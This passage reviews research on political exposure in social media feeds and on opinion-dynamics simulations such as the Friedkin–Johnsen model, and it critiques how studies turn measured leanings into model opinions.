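In the Twitter audit, accounts with one-sided networks got one-sided feeds, whichever feed they used. This is strong evidence about the average leaning of a feed, but weaker evidence about the range of leanings in it. Also, when an account never clicks, the algorithm has little information about it besides its network.

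The Facebook data show that friends' leanings can mispredict exposure. Among friends who stated an ideology, the median liberal had 20% conservative friends and the median conservative had 18% liberal friends. Liberals therefore had slightly more diverse ties, yet only 24% of the news their friends shared was cross-cutting, compared with 35% for conservatives. The tie percentages count each friend equally, but the news that reached people depended on what each friend shared and how much. Moderate friends, who don't count as cross-cutting ties, can also share cross-cutting news.

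Low edge diversity is therefore a reasonable warning sign of one-sided exposure when the differences between networks are large, as they were between the test accounts. When the difference is small, such as the two percentage points between liberals and conservatives, the group with lower edge diversity can have the less one-sided exposure.

### Researchers' access to platform data

The largest exposure studies all depended on Facebook's cooperation. Facebook employed the researchers behind the 2015 study. From 2018, the Social Science One programme gave outsiders data on shared links, with random noise added to protect privacy. Messing, who led the programme's technical work, came to think this model was unsuitable for ground-breaking research. In the 2020 collaboration, academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication, but Meta staff worked with them on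 the code.

Gauthier and colleagues avoided these conditions by using a setting that X offered to everyone. But for most participants they had to rely on self-reports of which feed they had used, and their sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU, and to let qualifying researchers use publicly available data. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply through national regulators for data that isn't public. In principle, this could include records of which posts people saw. But Article 40 doesn't give researchers the right to change anyone's feed, so outside researchers who want to run an experiment still need the platform's help, a browser extension or a setting that users can switch themselves.

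## Simulations that take estimated leanings as their starting opinions

Field experiments can't show what would happen if a platform changed its recommendations for everyone, so researchers often use simulations. They start with a network whose accounts already have leaning scores and apply rules they have written for how articles spread or how people influence one another. Errors in the scores, and mistakes about what the scores represent, carry over into the results.

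### Recommending articles to widen exposure

Aslay and colleagues looked for an algorithm that chooses which articles a platform should recommend to which users so that people across the network encounter a wider range of leanings. Each simulation has 25 articles with leanings evenly spaced from −1 to +1. The platform can make only five recommendations in the small networks and 50 in the larger ones.

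A user's exposure score is the range of leanings described earlier, which includes the user's own. If an article at +0.1 reaches a user at −0.5, the score is 0.6. A second article at −0.2 doesn't change the score, while one at +0.9 raises it to 1.4. The algorithm tries to maximise the sum of all users' scores.

A user who receives an article gets one attempt to pass it on to each follower. The probability of success depends on d, the larger of the article's distances from the sender and the receiver. Suppose the sender is at 0.4, the receiver at 0.8 and the article at −0.2. The distances are 0.6 and 1.0, so d is 1.0. The table shows the probability of spreading under three rules and the algorithm's total score under each rule in one network of 577 Twitter users.

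| Rule | Formula | Chance of spreading when d = 1 | Total exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 × (1 − d/2) | 0.125 | 574 |
| Gentle exponential | 0.25 × e⁻ᵈ | 0.092 | 550 |
| Steep exponential | 0.25 × e⁻²ᵈ | 0.034 | 308 |

Under these rules, a left-wing article widens the range of a right-wing user who receives it, but that user's followers probably won't see it. An article closer to the user's own leaning spreads further but widens each reader's range less. The algorithm repeatedly adds the recommendation with the largest expected gain, and it scored higher than three simpler strategies on every network.

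### How the spreading rule affects the results

The total score falls from 574 to 308 although the users, ties and leanings stay the same. The fall would be larger if the algorithm didn't choose new recommendations for each rule. One of the simpler strategies, which always gives well-connected users the article furthest from their own leaning, scores 449 under the linear rule and 71 under the steep one. Giving the same users the most similar article scores about the same under the linear rule (450) but more than three times as much under the steep one (259).

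The rule also changes what the algorithm recommends. In this network, the average distance between a user and the recommended article falls from 0.97 under the linear rule to 0.23 under the steep one. In a sparser network of 2,719 users, the distance rises from 1.32 to 1.92, because articles hardly spread there under the steep rule and the algorithm gains most by widening the recipients' own ranges.

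The three rules are assumptions, not estimates from data. In the Facebook study described earlier, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting link than on a like-minded one, and conservatives were 17% less likely. By comparison, raising d from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of spreading by 50% under the linear rule and by 86% under the steep one. Sharing an article is a bigger commitment than clicking on it, so a larger drop is plausible, but researchers would need sharing data to choose among the three rules.

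Aslay and colleagues took leanings from three kinds of source:

- **Follows:** the Twitter networks mostly use the follow-based scores of Barberá and colleagues, rescaled to run from −1 to +1.
- **Retweets:** six Twitter networks about two-sided topics, such as abortion and Brexit, use each user's estimated probability of retweeting either side.
- **Publication venues:** three networks of co-authors use the places where researchers publish, so these leanings aren't political.

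The spreading rules treat a distance of 1.0 the same way in every network, although the scores don't share a unit. If a different rescaling of follow-based scores halved the users' leanings to 0.2 and 0.4 but left the article at −0.2, d would fall to 0.6, and the chance of spreading under the steep rule would rise from 0.034 to 0.075.

Aslay and colleagues plot the leaning differences across ties for every network, and these differences limit how easily articles can spread. No article can be close to both users when their leanings are far apart, so d is always at least half the gap between them. Under the steep rule, an article has at most a 6% chance of spreading across a gap of 1.4, compared with up to 25% between two users with the same leaning. Independent errors in the scores make gaps look wider, so they would tend to slow the simulated spread.

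### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

In these simulations, articles spread but nobody's leaning changes. The Friedkin–Johnsen model instead simulates how people influence one another. Each person has an innate opinion s, which never changes, and an expressed opinion z, which does. In every round, a person's new expressed opinion is an average of their own innate opinion and their contacts' expressed opinions:

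zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ zⱼ) / (1 + Σ wᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between i and j, and the sums run over i's contacts.

Suppose Uma's innate opinion is −1, Vic's is +1, and they have a tie of strength 1. They start by expressing their innate opinions. In the first round, each averages −1 and +1 and moves to 0. In the second, Uma averages her innate −1 with Vic's 0 and moves to −0.5, while Vic moves to +0.5. In the third, Uma moves to −0.25 and Vic to +0.25. Their expressed opinions eventually settle at −1/3 for Uma and +1/3 for Vic.

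For a network of any size, the final expressed opinions are

z = (I + L)⁻¹s

where I is the identity matrix and L, the Laplacian, is a table that describes the ties. Each person's total tie strength is on the diagonal of L, and minus the strength of the tie between each pair is in the other cells. For Uma and Vic, I + L has 2 in both diagonal cells and −1 in the other two.

Musco and colleagues summarise the outcome with the polarisation–disagreement index, which adds the two sums described earlier, both calculated from the expressed opinions. For Uma and Vic, polarisation is 0.22 and disagreement is 0.44, so the index is 0.67. Without their tie, the index would be 2, all of it from polarisation.

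In an example by Musco and colleagues, two people have an innate opinion of 0 and a third has an innate opinion of 1. Connecting the two who agree leaves the index at 0.67. Connecting one of them to the third person lowers it to 0.33, of which 0.22 is polarisation and 0.11 is disagreement. In this model, contact only pulls people together, so adding a tie never raises the index. A simulation based on this model can't test whether contact with opponents sometimes drives people further apart.

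Musco and colleagues also searched for the ties that would minimise the index in two real networks, keeping the total tie strength fixed. For 556 Reddit users, they report that the index fell about 60,000-fold, from 138.02 to 0.0022. The starting value is probably wrong, because it is close to the maximum possible. With opinions between 0 and 1, the index can't exceed a quarter of the number of people, which is 139 here, and it reaches that maximum only if half the people hold opinion 0, half hold opinion 1, and no tie joins the two groups.

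*Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (Tu, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) gives statistics for the same network that imply an index of about 0.04. It reports an average innate opinion of 0.498, and 556 × 0.498² is 137.9, so Musco and colleagues seem not to have subtracted the average when they calculated the starting value. If so, the real improvement was about 19-fold. Their starting value for the other network, 199.84 for 548 Twitter users, also exceeds the maximum of 137.

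### Measured leanings as innate or expressed opinions

To run the model, a researcher must decide whether measured leanings are innate or expressed opinions. "Expressed" seems more natural, because follows, retweets and posts are visible behaviour that other people may already have influenced. Entering such scores as innate opinions applies social influence a second time. If Uma and Vic have measured leanings of −1 and +1, the model moves them to −1/3 and +1/3, which cuts the gap from 2 to 2/3.

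The alternative is to treat the scores as expressed opinions and work backwards. Neumann, Dong and Peng (2024), in *Sublinear-Time Opinion Estimation in the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, use the formula s = (I + L)z, which for one person is equivalent to

sᵢ = zᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)

So a person's innate opinion is their expressed opinion plus the sum of the leaning differences across their ties. For Uma, this gives −1 − 2 = −3, and for Vic it gives +3. Both values fall outside the scale of −1 to +1, so with a tie of strength 1, no innate opinions on that scale could have produced the measured leanings.

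Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, work backwards in this way, then replace any result below −1 with −1 and any result above +1 with +1. Uma and Vic would then have innate opinions of −1 and +1, from which the model would produce expressed opinions of −1/3 and +1/3. A simulation using these adjusted values therefore wouldn't reproduce the estimated leanings.

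Working backwards from expressed to innate opinions also magnifies measurement errors. For someone with ten ties of strength 1, the formula multiplies their own score by 11 and subtracts each contact's score once. If the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in the innate opinion has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(11² + 10), or about 2.3, which is more than the full width of the scale. Neumann and colleagues recovered innate opinions with an average error of about 0.001, but they generated the opinions themselves and knew the expressed ones exactly.

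Treating the scores as innate opinions has the opposite problem, because it removes most of the differences between people. Tu and colleagues used follow-based scores as the innate opinions of 3,999 Twitter users, on a scale from 0 to 1. These innate opinions have a standard deviation of 0.302, but the published polarisation implies a standard deviation of only 0.042 for the expressed opinions. The average user has 111 ties, so if each tie has strength 1, that user's innate opinion makes up less than 1% of their expressed opinion.

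The gap between the two readings depends on tie strength. If Uma and Vic have innate opinions of −1 and +1 and a tie of strength w, their expressed opinions settle at ∓1/(1 + 2w). When w is 0.1, these are −0.83 and +0.83. Treating −1 and +1 as expressed opinions instead and working backwards gives innate opinions of −1.2 and +1.2, so the choice matters much less than when w is 1. But a list of follows doesn't include how strongly people influence one another, and setting every tie strength to 1 is only a convention.

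### Large effects from small baselines

Chitra and Musco used the model to test whether recommendations could create echo chambers. In their simulation, a platform repeatedly adjusts tie strengths to reduce disagreement, without changing any user's total amount of interaction. When they allowed fairly large adjustments, polarisation rose about 60-fold in the Twitter network and about 700-fold in the Reddit network. With smaller adjustments, disagreement in the Reddit network also rose, even though the adjustments were meant to reduce it.

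These multiples are large partly because the model starts close to consensus. Chitra and Musco analyse a population with half the innate opinions at −1 and half at +1. If people have c ties to the other side on average, polarisation per person is roughly

1 / (2c + 1)²

Polarisation is 1/441 of its maximum with ten such ties per person and 1/9 with one, which is 49 times as high. The number of ties within each side doesn't enter the formula, so a person with one opposing contact and a hundred like-minded ones moves as far towards the centre as a person with only the opposing contact. Reporting only the ratio could make a small change sound dramatic, so a study should also give polarisation before and after.

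Disagreement is particularly sensitive to small errors because it depends on the tiny differences in opinion that remain between connected people. When Neumann and colleagues estimated the model's outcomes from a sample of users' innate opinions, their estimates of disagreement were off by 31–52% on average, depending on the network. Their estimates of polarisation were off by less than 4%.

### One dataset in several studies

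The 548-user Twitter network comes from De and colleagues, who collected tweets about the 2013 Delhi assembly election and converted the text into numerical opinions. Later studies used these numbers differently.

| Study | How the scores enter the model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Musco and colleagues | As innate opinions from 0 to 1 | Find ties that reduce polarisation and disagreement |
| Chitra and Musco | As expressed opinions, converted to innate ones between −1 and +1 | Test whether a platform could increase polarisation |
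| Tu and colleagues | As innate opinions from 0 to 1 | Find users whom an attacker could radicalise to increase disagreement |

It is also unclear what political position the numbers represent. Chitra and Musco say the numbers come from sentiment analysis, which estimates how positive or negative a text is. Three parties won roughly equal shares of the vote in Delhi, so an average sentiment score may not show which party a user supported.

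A more basic problem with the Reddit data is that the opinions may not come from users' posts. Musco and colleagues say they do, as do Chitra and Musco, but Tu and colleagues report that Musco and colleagues generated them from a random distribution. The ties are also a problem, because they join people who posted in at least two of the same forums besides the politics one. The model assumes that these people influence each other, but they may never have read each other's posts.

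Researchers have used follow-based scores in just as many ways. Aslay and colleagues use them as leanings that affect what people share. Tu and colleagues use similar scores as private innate opinions, although the scores come from public follows. In *Tell me something my friends do not know*, Matakos and Gionis (2018) use them as "exposure", the leaning of the content a person consumes.

Matakos and Gionis try to maximise the sum of squared differences across ties, which they call diversity. Musco and colleagues call the same sum disagreement and try to reduce it. Which aim is better depends on whether the numbers represent what people read or what they believe. It may be good for debate if friends read different newspapers, but opposing views may strain their friendship.

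The diversity index can also rise without anyone reading more varied content. Matakos and Gionis assigned each of 200,073 Twitter users to one of two sides and let an algorithm switch the exposure of 0.1% of them, about 200 accounts. Their totals appear to count cross-cutting ties, which would mean that the share of such ties rose from 6% to 42%. But the 200 accounts only switch from one side's content to the other's, and what their contacts read doesn't change.

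### Rescaling and flipping the scores

Tu and colleagues start with follow-based scores between −2 and 2 and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. They create smaller networks by picking a random user and adding that user's contacts, then the contacts' contacts, and so on. Because connected people tend to have similar leanings, this can produce a one-sided sample. In two networks, the average score was at least 0.85.

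In the simulated attack, the attacker changes some users' innate opinions to 1, which means "radicalised". This would have little effect in two of the networks, where most users were already near 1, so Tu and colleagues replaced every score s in those networks with 1 − s. The flip doesn't change the initial polarisation or disagreement, because it preserves all distances between users' opinions.

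However, flipping the opinions greatly changes the effect of the attack. In one of the flipped networks, the average innate opinion is 0.075, so it must have been 0.925 before. Radicalising an average user now means moving them by 0.925 instead of 0.075, about 12 times as far. Radicalising 1% of users in this network raised disagreement by 334%. The increase was 7% in the unflipped network of 3,999 users, where innate opinions were much more spread out.

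High scores are right-wing on Barberá's original scale. If Tu and colleagues kept that direction, the flip means that people "radicalised" by the attack move to the far right in some networks and to the far left in others.

Some uses of such a model may not require accurate leanings. An attacker who knew only the ties raised disagreement in the flipped network by 315%, nearly as much as one who also knew everyone's opinion. Knowing opinions helped most in the network of 3,999 users, where it made the attack about 40% more effective.

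The same dataset name can also refer to different networks. Aslay and colleagues and Tu and colleagues both use a network called Tweet:M5, but the first has 5,183 users connected by exchanges of tweets and the second has 4,999 users connected by follows. Anyone comparing results should check the numbers of users and ties, the direction of the scale, and whether the scores are measured or random.

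### Comparing simulations with real behaviour

A simulation can produce a realistic network even if its simulated opinions are unrealistic. *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco, 2023) simulates people who tend to drop contacts they disagree with, while a platform recommends friends of friends. Polarisation usually rose substantially only when both happened.

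The model's networks began with random ties and came to resemble real social networks in the number of contacts people had and in how often two people who shared a contact were also tied to each other. This supports the model's rules for making and dropping ties, but it doesn't test the rules for opinions. The innate opinions in these simulations were random even when the starting network came from Twitter.

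A simulation's outcome also depends on the opinion model. The survey *Opinion dynamics* covers nine kinds of model with discrete opinions and five with continuous ones. One of these, the DeGroot model, is similar to the Friedkin–Johnsen model but has no permanent innate opinions, and everyone in a connected network eventually agrees whatever their starting leanings were. It is therefore unsuitable for studying lasting polarisation.

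Field experiments can test the strength of social influence assumed in such models. One example is the Facebook experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources. If like-minded sources count as +1, cross-cutting ones as −1 and the rest as 0, the average leaning of a participant's feed fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

If the feed acts like ten contacts with ties of strength 1, the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts that a participant's expressed opinion would eventually move by 10/11 of that change, or about 0.22. A standard deviation can't exceed 1 on a scale from −1 to +1, so this is at least 0.22 standard deviations. The experiment ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The predicted effect would stay below that limit only if the ten ties had a combined strength of less than about 1, rather than 10.

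This comparison is rough because the experiment has its own limits and a source's average leaning isn't the same as the opinion in each post. But it suggests that giving every tie a strength of 1 can greatly overstate how much people's feeds change their views. A researcher could instead choose tie strengths that reproduce the results of such experiments, then test whether the simulation's conclusions still hold.
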